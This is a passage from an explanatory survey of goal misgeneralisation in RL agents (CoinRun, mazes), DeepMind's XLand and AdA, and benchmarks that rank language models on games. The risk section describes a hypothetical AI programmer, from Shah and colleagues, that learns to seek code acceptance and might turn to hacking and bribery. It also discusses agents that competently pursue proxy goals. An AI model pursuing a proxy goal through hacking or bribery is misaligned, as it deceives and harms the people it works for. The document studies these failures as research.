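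This behaviour is consistent with having learned either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To test which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the player could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So one part of the agent had learned to associate the wall with reward while another had learned to move right, and neither had learned to seek the coin.

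Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it, and doing so in a larger share of levels made them more likely still.

Similar failures occurred in other games. Agents controlling a mouse in a maze were trained with the cheese always in the top right corner, and they still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In a game that rewarded opening chests, keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test. The agents went out of their way to collect every key, even though half of them were useless.

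### Why the skill generalises and the goal does not

CoinRun's generator varied the pits, platforms and monsters from level to level, so an agent that could handle only familiar arrangements lost points, and training corrected this. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that ran for the coin earned the same reward as one that ran to the right, so the reward did not favour either behaviour. Which one the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to learn, and moving right does not require recognising a coin.

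Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this argument precise. Call the goal that the designers intend the true goal, and the one that happens to coincide with it in training the proxy. Suppose that the two call for different behaviour in a share $\alpha$ of the levels, and that an agent following the proxy plays perfectly in all the others. If the maximum score per level is 1, its average score falls short of the best possible by

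$$\text{shortfall} = \alpha \, d \le \alpha$$

where $d$ is its average loss on the levels where the goals differ. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it half the time, so that $d = 0.5$. If the coin is out of place in 2% of the levels, ignoring it costs the agent 1% of its reward. Training that gets within 1% of the best possible score could stop there. If the coin is out of place in every level, the same agent loses half its reward.

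Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can count as nearly optimal in training and still follow the proxy if $\alpha$ is small enough. The proof shows only that this can happen. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to teach most agents the right goal.

The formula also shows why a standard held-out test cannot detect the problem. If the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, $\alpha$ is zero in both the training and test levels. An agent that ignores coins then gets the full score, and the generalisation gap can be zero. More levels from the same generator would not help. The tester has to suspect that the coin's position matters and change it on purpose, as HackAtari did with features of Atari games.

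The defence of the Atari agents applies here too, since nothing in training showed that the coin mattered. Langosco and colleagues' other maze experiment supports this. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. That choice is wrong only if the designers cared about lines rather than yellow things. But as with Atari, the defence does not make the agents safer to use.

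### Why this matters for risk

An agent that loses its skills in a new situation can cause accidents, but one that keeps them can work effectively towards a bad outcome. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the bot with one that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing points, although it could see the penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

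Shah and colleagues extend this to a hypothetical AI programmer. Its developers reward it when people accept its code, and it learns to seek acceptance rather than to write useful code. As long as useful code is the best way to win acceptance, nobody can see the difference. A more capable system might find that hacking and bribery work better. Shah and colleagues consider this story quite implausible, but know of no technical reason why such a catastrophe couldn't happen. They also note that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce the failure, so these examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

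A high score on held-out CoinRun levels is evidence that an agent can run, jump and avoid monsters in new places, but not of what it will use those skills for. This limits how well game scores can measure danger, because better skills make a wrong goal more harmful.

### Preventing and predicting the wrong goal

Later work shows that the 2% figure was specific to CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid games modelled on the earlier experiments and varied the share of levels in which the true goal and the proxy differed. With ordinary training, such levels had to make up about 10% of the total to fix the problem in two of the games, and 1% in the third.

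They then let a second program choose the training levels by regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. If the mouse runs to an empty corner instead of to the cheese, regret is high, so the program has the agent play that level again. Rare but informative levels then take up more of the training. In the cheese maze, all the regret-based methods taught the right goal when only 1% of the levels were varied, while ordinary training failed. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

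That version relied on a program that calculated the best possible score exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests. Choosing levels by regret also works only if informative levels already exist or the program can create them by editing others.

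Armstrong and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity after training. Their method, which belongs to the company Aligned AI, used unrewarded levels with moved coins to produce two candidate goals. After a person picked the right one, the agent trained on its own estimate of the reward and got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The original agent got it in 59.1%, but had not practised on levels with moved coins.

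In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask whether one can predict what an agent will pursue. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour it had not seen in training. Training did not determine which object an agent should choose, but the choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs that were not used to calculate the scores.

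Agents in these mazes usually followed shape over colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents had followed colour, so it would be unwise to assume that agents always prefer the same feature. Agents also tended to keep goals from the first stage of training through the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result. Brown and Young's model predicts such preferences from an agent's training history with good accuracy, but so far it covers only simple mazes with a few shapes and colours.

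Another approach is to make the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree. The agent trained in a small world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that one layout but not to seek the goal in general, which its score on the training layout could not have shown.

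### New levels are not new games

In Procgen, agents were tested on new levels of the game they had trained on, not on other games. A network trained on CoinRun, for example, played new CoinRun levels but never Heist. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes this clearly, as a test on unseen levels "with the same underlying mechanics". Other descriptions are easier to misread. Cobbe and colleagues present the benchmark as a response to the challenge of "generalizing across environments", but they also call each of the 16 games an "environment", so a reader could conclude that an agent learned some of the games and then played others.

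Good held-out scores in all 16 games would therefore still show algorithm reuse, as with Agent57, although each specialist could also handle new layouts. The other experiments suggest that agents could struggle with a new game. The *Frogs* agent failed on levels designed by people, and the CoinRun agents failed when one object was moved. A new game can change the layout, goal and rules at once. Training agents for that requires a generator that varies the goals and rules as well as the levels, as DeepMind's XLand does.

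## XLand: training across a generated space of 3D games

DeepMind's XLand generates both the levels and the goals of its games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained one network on hundreds of thousands of small 3D games and then tested it on games it had never played. How well "generally capable" describes the network depends on how different the test games were from the training games.

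### How XLand builds a task

An XLand task consists of a world, the other players and a goal for each player. A program builds the world out of floor tiles and ramps at several heights, then scatters black, purple and yellow objects in it. Each player sees the world from its own position and carries either a gadget that freezes an object in place for five seconds or one that removes an object or a player for three seconds. A match lasts two minutes, or 900 steps.

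The goals use four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applied to the players, the objects and the coloured floors, these give 212 basic statements, such as "the black cube is on the blue floor". A goal combines such statements, or their opposites, with "and" and "or". In a game called Capture the Cube, the two goals are:

```
Player 1: on(black cube, blue floor) and not on(black cube, red floor)
Player 2: on(black cube, red floor) and not on(black cube, blue floor)
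```

A player earns one point for every step at which its goal is true:

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

Here $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 if statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in situation $s$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". A player that holds the purple sphere but is far from the yellow one gets $\min(1, 0) = 0$ for the first option. If it can also see its opponent, it gets 1 for the second option, so it earns the point.

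The agent receives its own goal in this notation, but not the other players' goals or its own score. It has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

Worlds of nine by nine tiles have more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts, and goals with three options, each made of three statements, allow more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. These figures are a poor measure of the number of different skills, since "hold the yellow sphere" and "hold the purple sphere" count as separate goals.

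### The training loop

A beginner would learn nothing from most of these tasks, because it would never earn a point by chance. DeepMind therefore combined ordinary RL with three other processes:

1. **Task selection.** The agent plays each proposed task ten times, and so does a control program that acts at random. The task enters training only if the agent rarely scores high, reliably beats the control, and the control does badly. With one possible group of settings, the system rejects a task if the agent earns more than 450 points in any attempt, or if it fails to beat the control by at least 2 points in all ten.
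2. **Populations.** Several agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds for selecting tasks. From time to time the system compares two of them. If one is clearly better, a copy of it replaces the other, with slightly altered thresholds.
3. **Generations.** New networks start with random weights and first learn to imitate the best agent of the previous generation, through the kind of distillation that Actor-Mimic used. They then continue with RL, and the old agent joins the pool of other players.

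Training ran for five generations. In the first two, the agent earned a reward for making its goal true and then another for making it false again, which encouraged it to move things around. Later generations used the normal reward.

Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps, on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). At normal speed, that is about 850 years of play. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes a very rough estimate of half a million dollars for the whole project.

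Task selection seems to have mattered most. When Stooke and colleagues removed it from a later generation, performance on the agent's weaker tasks fell by about 65%, compared with about 20% when they removed the population process.

### Why DeepMind used percentiles

Deciding which of two agents is better requires summarising thousands of scores. As with Atari games, raw points are not comparable between tasks, so Stooke and colleagues divided each score by an estimate of the best score obtainable on that task, based on the best mixture of agents they had trained so far.

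A mean of these adjusted scores can still hide failures. Suppose that one agent scores 1 on four tasks out of ten and 0 on the other six, while a second scores 0.3 on all ten:

| | Mean | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | **0.4** | 0 | 0 |
| Generalist | 0.3 | **0.3** | **0.3** |

The specialist has the higher mean score, although it fails at most of the tasks. DeepMind preferred broad ability to narrow skill and wanted agents to fail completely as rarely as possible, so it used a rule that ranks the generalist higher. One agent is better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile from the lowest score to the median, and strictly better at one or more.

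Judging agents by their single worst score would also penalise failure, but some XLand tasks are impossible, so every agent would get zero.

Under this rule, many comparisons have no winner. For example, an agent that scores 1 on eight tasks and 0 on two is neither better nor worse than one that scores 0.7 on all ten. The rule also ignores how well an agent does on the better half of its tasks. In practice, the later generations used only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles.

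### Results on held-out tasks

The main test set had 1,678 combinations of a world and a game. The agent played each one with seven different co-players, which made 11,746 tasks. DeepMind kept all these worlds and games out of training, along with copies of the games that differed only in the colours of the objects.

| | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one point | 91% | 95% |
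| 10th percentile of adjusted scores | 23% | 82% |
| Median adjusted score | 79% | 112% |

The final agent scored nothing on about 5% of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues concluded that a person could not have succeeded at these either. Most of them required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. The agent therefore scored in every generated test task that was possible, which is impressive for games it had not practised. But a single point out of 900 counted as scoring, and the median of 112% is relative to other DeepMind agents, not to people.

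Stooke and colleagues also designed 42 tasks by hand. In hide and seek, the final agent ran from the seeker, often up a ramp and around to the far side of a platform. As the seeker, it stayed close behind its opponent. Hide and seek was not in the training set, but the agent had played other games in which its goal was to see the other player.

One task put a purple pyramid on a high floor with no ramp, a situation the training generator never produced. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab and walked up it. The agent may have been looking for a way up, or may have learned that moving things around often helps when nothing else works. DeepMind acknowledges that such behaviour often looks accidental, though it occurs consistently.

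The agent never scored in some of the hand-designed tasks. It could not build several ramps in a row or lead a player that was following it to a chosen floor. When it had to bridge a chasm, it fell in and could not get out. None of its training worlds had contained such a trap. According to the LessWrong essay, people could easily do the tasks it lists as failures. The claim that the agent scored in every humanly solvable test therefore holds only for the generated tasks.

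Stooke and colleagues then trained the agent for 100 million more steps on each of several hand-designed tasks and compared it with a fresh network that got the same amount of training. As a share of the maximum 900 points, the average scores were:

| Fresh network | XLand agent, no extra training | XLand agent, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 39% | 77% |

This is strong evidence of positive transfer within XLand. The fine-tuned agent learned to lead the follower to the right floor. The extra training took half an hour of computing time but amounted to about five months of play at normal speed.

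Networks trained from scratch for 100 million steps failed at most of the tasks. The XLand agent's earlier training was 2,000 times as long, so this result doesn't fully support the statement in DeepMind's announcement that agents trained from scratch "cannot learn these tasks at all".

### AdA: learning during the test

The XLand agent got one attempt at each test task. Its successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), got several attempts and remembered the earlier ones. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) wanted an agent that could work out an unfamiliar rule within minutes without changing its network's weights.

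A later version of XLand added rules that transform objects. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and be replaced by a purple cube. Some tasks hide these rules, so the player has to discover them by experimenting. A wrong combination can use up objects the player needs.

AdA learned to experiment through meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to learn. During training, it played each task up to six times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds each. The task reset after each attempt, but AdA's memory carried over. An agent that used its first attempts to discover the rules could earn more reward in later ones, so training encouraged useful exploration.

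AdA's final score improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one task, it tried different pairs of objects until it found the right pair, then collected it more quickly on later attempts.

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with trained human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. Median scores rose with practice for both, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the human players on most tasks. The players reported lag in the game, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly each learned than of how skilled each was.

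People also solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely happens in XLand's generated tasks. AdA solved a task that people failed, probably because it required very precise control.

Several changes to training affected how well AdA adapted:

- **Network size.** Bauer and colleagues varied the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million weights. Larger networks did better, especially on harder tasks and when they had more attempts.
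- **Task variety.** Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million. The difference was larger for the bigger network, which suggests that it overfitted more to the smaller pool.
- **Distillation.** Without a teacher to imitate at first, the largest network did much worse than one with 23 million weights. With a teacher, it did better.
- **Number of attempts.** Agents that had trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after 13. Training with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory let them improve for over half an hour.

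Training on a wider variety of tasks helped AdA with new tasks from the same generator, but the experiment did not test whether it would help in a different game.

### How general is "generally capable"?

XLand's held-out tasks were new in some respects and familiar in others:

| Part of the task | In the held-out tests |
|---|---|
| Controls, movement and physics | Same as in training |
| Types of object and goal vocabulary | Same as in training |
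| World | New arrangement of familiar pieces |
| Goal | New combination of familiar statements |
| Other players | Trained agents it had not met, one that stood still and one that moved at random |

This is a harder test than Procgen's because the goal changes as well as the layout. It also addresses part of the problem in CoinRun, because an XLand agent cannot succeed by always running to the same place when the next task may reward something else. Stooke and colleagues also changed the agent's goal midway through each of 500 simple tasks. The agent did almost exactly as well as when it started afresh with the new goal, although its goal had never changed during a match in training.

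But the agent never had to learn new controls or what kinds of goals exist. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* adds that DeepMind built the goal format into the network, with a separate copy of one component for each option joined by "or". When the agent switches between options, it is partly using a structure that its designers supplied. DeepMind also trained the network with labels showing whether each statement in its goal was true. Outside XLand, developers would rarely have such complete labels.

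The failures suggest that both agents were limited by what their training tasks covered. The XLand agent fell into a chasm after training in worlds without traps, and AdA failed to use a tool in a way its training tasks almost never required. Human demonstrations helped AdA with some tasks but could not make up for gaps in its training tasks. The agents could recombine what they had learned in the generated tasks, and sometimes went a little further, as with the improvised ramp.

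Stooke and colleagues' conclusion describes their aim as agents that are "generally capable in this environment space". DeepMind's announcement uses a similarly cautious phrase, "starting to be generally capable within this task space". The paper's abstract extends the claim to "this vast space and beyond", but even the hand-designed tasks used XLand's controls, physics and goal vocabulary. The evidence supports the narrower claim of broad skill within one family of games.

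Like the board-game programs' scores, high XLand scores do not indicate dangerous capabilities, but the training method could matter more. Selecting tasks of suitable difficulty should be useful wherever a program can generate problems and check the answers, including in parts of programming and computer security.

### From XLand to learned worlds

XLand's designers had to specify every type of object and every relation. A reader who had worked on RL in randomised environments commented under the LessWrong essay, predicting that extending this approach to realistic worlds would be extremely expensive. The reader also thought agents would exploit errors in the simulated physics, and suggested starting from a pretrained model so that agents would not have to learn everything from scratch.

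Later work at DeepMind turned to pretrained models. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues, including some of AdA's developers, wrote that AI which keeps improving itself without limit "remains elusive", and proposed building open-ended systems on large pretrained models. SIMA 2, which Bolton and colleagues built around Gemini, also starts with knowledge that the XLand agents lacked.

The worlds also changed, and world models can now generate them. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, often in response to an agent's actions, so it can serve as a simulator that nobody had to program by hand. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes such models as a popular route to agents that can handle many environments. DeepMind's Genie 4, announced in October, generates interactive worlds in real time, with sound and simulated physics (Hadsell, Rivas and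 Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). Google opened it to some of its paying subscribers in November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

An agent training in a generated world also needs a way to measure success. XLand's program tracked the position of every object, so it could check exactly whether a goal had been met. *RoboScape-R* (2025), a system for training robots, has to estimate success instead. Its world model predicts the next image after each action, and part of the reward depends on how closely that image resembles a picture of the goal. *World-Gymnast* (2026) also improves robot policies through RL inside a learned world model, including in scenes for which it has no expert demonstrations. Learned worlds may be more varied than XLand, but an agent could learn to exploit their false predictions and then fail with a real robot.

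Starting with a pretrained model does not guarantee transfer either. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested transfer between environments that differed in their observations, actions and required knowledge, which made the test stricter than XLand's in one respect. Language models trained by RL in some text-based environments gained an average of 3.3 to 3.4 percentage points in others. Training a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions with a search tool raised its score on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, by 18.5 points. But training on BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world tasks, cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

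## Language models ranked by games: BALROG, lmgame-Bench, AI GameStore and GENSTRAT

XLand's agents learned only by playing. Large language models such as GPT-6 Astra can play games through a harness, but they also write programs and solve maths problems. Researchers can therefore check whether models rank in the same order on games as on these other tasks.

Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) claims that mastering diverse games demonstrates "proficiency across distinct cognitive skills". If the skills are distinct, models should often rank differently from one game to another. Nearly identical rankings in every game may mean that the results depend mostly on something the games have in common.

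### Four collections of games

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines six existing RL environments, from BabyAI, a simple grid world, to NetHack, a large and difficult dungeon game. Three of the environments give 100 points for a completed task and nothing otherwise, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The NetHack score depends on how deep in the dungeon the model gets and how much experience its character gains. At the launch in November 2024, GPT-4o had the best overall score, 32%, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. It scored 78% in BabyAI and 33% in Crafter, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*.

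Those scores are now out of date. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed 65% of the tasks it tried in MiniHack, one of BALROG's harder environments, and 85% when testers changed how they presented the game.

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses six well-known games: *Sokoban*, *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush*, *Super Mario Bros.* and the courtroom drama *Ace Attorney*. Its harness has separate parts for perception, memory and reasoning, which testers can switch on and off.

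AI GameStore is much larger, with 100 games. Ying and colleagues drew them from 7,500 entries in app-store charts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short versions, which people then corrected. In February 2026 they compared seven models with 106 people. Each person played ten games for two minutes each, so about ten people played each game. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

That figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root instead of adding them up:

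$$\text{mean} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{100} s_i \right)^{1/100}, \qquad s_i = 100 \times \frac{\text{model's points in game } i}{\text{median person's points}}$$

Ying and colleagues counted any $s_i$ below 1 as 1, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. They found that models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games and reached 10% to 30% of the human level in most of the others. The low overall score therefore reflects both near-zero scores in some games and weak play in many more. For example, a hypothetical model scoring 1 in 35 games and 25 in the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.1, compared with an arithmetic mean of 16.6. Unlike the usual Atari scale, this one does not subtract the points that random play would earn.

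The differences between the top six models were not statistically significant, so these results can't rank them. The results are also for models from 2025. GPT-6 Astra's 75% pass rate on a different set of minigames, which paused while it answered, suggests that newer models would do much better.

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets 170 tasks in 34 browser games. A program checks whether the model has succeeded by reading the game's internal state, which avoids the errors of judging from screenshots. In the main test, the game pauses while the model generates its next action. Ouyang and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and controls in April. Many made partial progress, but even the best fell far short of human performance.

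### How much the interface decides

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, measured how much the presentation of a game matters. They used Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and descends through nine floors. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, played the same game in three formats. Sol's average scores over five attempts were:

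| Format | What the model receives | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax's own text | A list of 99 map squares by coordinates, such as "-3, -1: tree" | 0.3% |
| Pixels | A picture of the same squares | 3.7% |
| Symbol grid | Nine rows of 11 symbols, with a key | **11.4%** |

The model, rules and memory system were the same each time. With the list, Sol had to work out from coordinates which squares were next to each other, while the symbol grid shows neighbouring squares as neighbouring symbols. The other two models also had their best averages with the symbol grid.

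Layout may not explain the whole gain, because the formats also differ slightly in content. The grid adds the player's position on the full map, but it uses one symbol for both grass and path, which the list distinguishes.

The effect was less consistent in BALROG's games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried symbol grids with five models in four of the games, for 20 comparisons. The grid raised 12 scores, lowered three and left five unchanged. The largest gain was Astra's rise from 65% to 85% in MiniHack, even though that game's original interface already included a map made of characters.

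Other parts of the harness matter too. Models played Craftax with either a basic harness or one that kept a structured memory and gave advice for each floor, such as when to stop gathering materials and go down. As Sol spent more effort on reasoning, its score levelled off near 11% with the basic harness but rose to 15.8% with the richer one. Astra reached 51.4% with the richer harness at maximum effort, although this was a single attempt.

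Results like these weaken comparisons between models and people. If a person scored 50% in Craftax, that score would be about 170 times Sol's with the text list but only four times Sol's with the symbol grid, so both ratios partly reflect the input format. If the person and the model see the same picture, the model may fail because it misreads the image, even if it could have planned well from an accurate description. Giving the model symbols removes that problem, but it also spares the model the work of interpreting the image, which the person still has to do.

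AI GameStore has the same difficulty. People watched the games at 60 frames per second, while models saw occasional screenshots but could think as long as they liked between moves. Most models took at least 20 minutes to play a two-minute game. Ying and colleagues argue that slow reactions don't explain the low scores, because models did about as badly in puzzles and other games that need little quick coordination. This is good evidence against blaming reaction time, but misreading screenshots could still have caused some of the failures.

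The interface is less of a problem for ranking models if it affects them all similarly. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for ten models with and without the lmgame-Bench harness. In *Candy Crush*, eight of the ten scored below random play without the harness, and nine scored above random play with it. Yet the order changed little. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and o3 rose from fourth to first, but the bottom four models kept their places.

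This does not always hold. In Craftax at high reasoning effort, Terra did better with the richer harness and Luna did better with the basic one.

### How to compare two rankings

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is:

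$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The five models below are made up:

| Model | Released | Game score | Coding score | Game rank | Coding rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 62 | 74 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2026 | 58 | 70 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2026 | 55 | 81 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2024 | 20 | 31 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
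| E | 2023 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. This correlation is fairly high, but with only five models, a random ordering of the coding ranks would give 0.7 or higher about one time in nine.

The example's second weakness is that the agreement comes entirely from the two old models, which are bad at both tasks. Among the three models from 2026, the correlation is −0.5. A buyer could rely on the game scores to choose between a 2023 model and a 2026 one, but not to choose between A, B and C.

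### lmgame-Bench and LearnArena

Hu, Huo and colleagues compared how models ranked in *lmgame-Bench*'s games with how they ranked on 20 other benchmarks. They left out *Super Mario Bros.* because its scores varied too much from run to run. Rankings in *Sokoban*, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, correlated strongly with rankings in maths and coding. Rankings in *Ace Attorney* correlated strongly with those on a language test. The researchers also modelled each game and benchmark as a mixture of a few underlying abilities, inferred from the pattern of scores.

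The evaluation covered only 13 models. Comparing five games with 20 benchmarks gives 100 correlations, and about five would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the games and benchmarks were unrelated. The individual correlations are best treated as hypotheses to test on new models.

*Sokoban*'s strong correlation with maths and coding could come mostly from the gap between reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and other models. Zhang and colleagues scored 13 models with the harness. The nine reasoning models all made some progress, while the other four (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) never got a box into place. The reasoning models were also much better at maths and coding. The correlation may therefore be of little use for predicting which of two reasoning models is the better programmer.

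A second study found much less agreement. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, built LearnArena, in which ten models played eight two-player games against the same opponent, Qwen2.5-32B. The games included draughts, *Stratego* and a contest of truth and deception. Before each match, a model received a summary of the rules, records of earlier matches and advice from its opponent, so the test was partly about learning. The ranking had these correlations with nine other benchmarks:

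| Benchmark | Main content | Correlation with LearnArena |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Following instructions | 0.66 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.53 |
| WizardLM | Following instructions | 0.44 |
| Self-Instruct | Following instructions | 0.43 |
| Vicuna | Following instructions | 0.25 |
| ARC, Winogrande, GSM8K | School science, common sense, arithmetic | near 0 |

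(This ARC is a set of school science questions and has no connection with Chollet's ARC puzzles.)

Hu, Lian and colleagues conclude that LearnArena measures something the other tests miss. They may be right, but noise could also explain the low correlations. Each model played 20 matches per game, so its average win rate over eight games has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Six of the ten models averaged between 45% and 51%, so another round of matches could easily reorder them. That instability limits how closely the ranking can match any other test's. With ten models, even a correlation of 0.66 is only just statistically significant.

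### GENSTRAT

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) collected far more data on a narrower type of game. Its program generates two-player card games with betting and hidden cards, related to simple forms of poker. It varies the deck, hand size, betting order and rules such as auctions or chances to look at an opponent's card. In one of the games, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight. A player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip, and each king in the final hand subtracts three points.

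GENSTRAT's games are new, so a model can't have memorised their solutions from its training text. It can still apply general knowledge of bluffing or probability, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

Shadarevian and colleagues chose 50 varied games from 2,000 and had 12 models play over 40,000 matches. The models played every deal twice and swapped seats in between, so neither could profit from better cards. Each model then got a rating, $\alpha$, which fits the results of all its matches:

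$$\text{expected margin of model } i \text{ over model } j = \alpha_i - \alpha_j$$

GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of 0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56. Astra's change in chips over a game should therefore be about 3.3 higher than Llama's. The order at the top is uncertain because the next three models' ratings fall within Astra's margin of error, which runs from 0.52 to 0.94.

Unlike the others, this study includes tests on further games. Before the first of these tests, Shadarevian and colleagues recorded how strong they expected each model to be, so they couldn't adjust their predictions afterwards.

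| New games | Models | Spearman correlation with the 50-game results |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh games from the same generator | 10 | 0.96 |
| Ten generated card games without betting | 10 | 0.83 |
| Six games of other types, taken one at a time | 10 | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games, combined | 10 | 0.95 |

The six games of other types were three card games, a board game with a partly hidden board, a market where firms compete over several rounds, and a contract negotiation. The ranking from all six combined matched the 50-game ranking more closely than the ranking from any one of them did. This is a good reason to test on many games, since luck and the peculiarities of each game partly cancel out.

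This is the best evidence so far that a ranking on some games can predict a ranking on others. The games differ more from one another than Procgen's levels, which share the same rules within each game, and more than XLand's tests, since bargaining over a contract has little in common with betting on cards. But all the games run on the same software, which gives the model a written rulebook and a menu of legal moves, so the results don't show whether the ranking would hold in games with moving images or games whose rules the player has to discover.

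The high correlations also depend on including weak models, as in the example with models A to E. The table below ranks only the five strongest models that played the six new games:

| | 50 generated games | Six new games, combined | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

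Among these five, the correlation between the first two columns is 0.7, the same as in the made-up example and just as easy to get by chance. GENSTRAT's ranking clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but whether it shows which of two top models is better is much less certain. Fable 5.1, for instance, came first of ten in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

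### Is it just general ability?

The last column of the table comes from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Shadarevian and colleagues used its ranking to check whether their own simply reflects how good the models are in general. Across 11 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.75.

They then calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things agree once a third is held fixed:

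$$\rho_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{xz}^2)(1 - \rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

Let $x$ be the 50-game ranking, $y$ the ranking on the six new games and $z$ the LMArena ranking. The correlation is 0.95 between $x$ and $y$, 0.72 between $y$ and $z$, and about 0.75 between $x$ and $z$. In the partial correlation between $x$ and $y$, controlling for $z$, the numerator is $0.95 - 0.75 \times 0.72 = 0.41$ and the denominator is about 0.46, which gives about 0.89. Shadarevian and colleagues report 0.90. Their 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because the comparison includes only ten models.

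So GENSTRAT's ranking contains information about play that LMArena's lacks, but that information may not be specific to strategy. LMArena measures which answers people like, including their tone and clarity, so it is only a rough guide to how well a model reasons. Models with the same LMArena score can still differ considerably in general reasoning ability, and better reasoning can raise both sets of game scores. A stricter test would also control for maths and coding results.

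Such a check matters because language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Epoch AI calculated the Spearman correlation for every pair among 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A correlation of about 0.7 between a game and a coding test is therefore to be expected of almost any two tests and doesn't indicate a special link between them.

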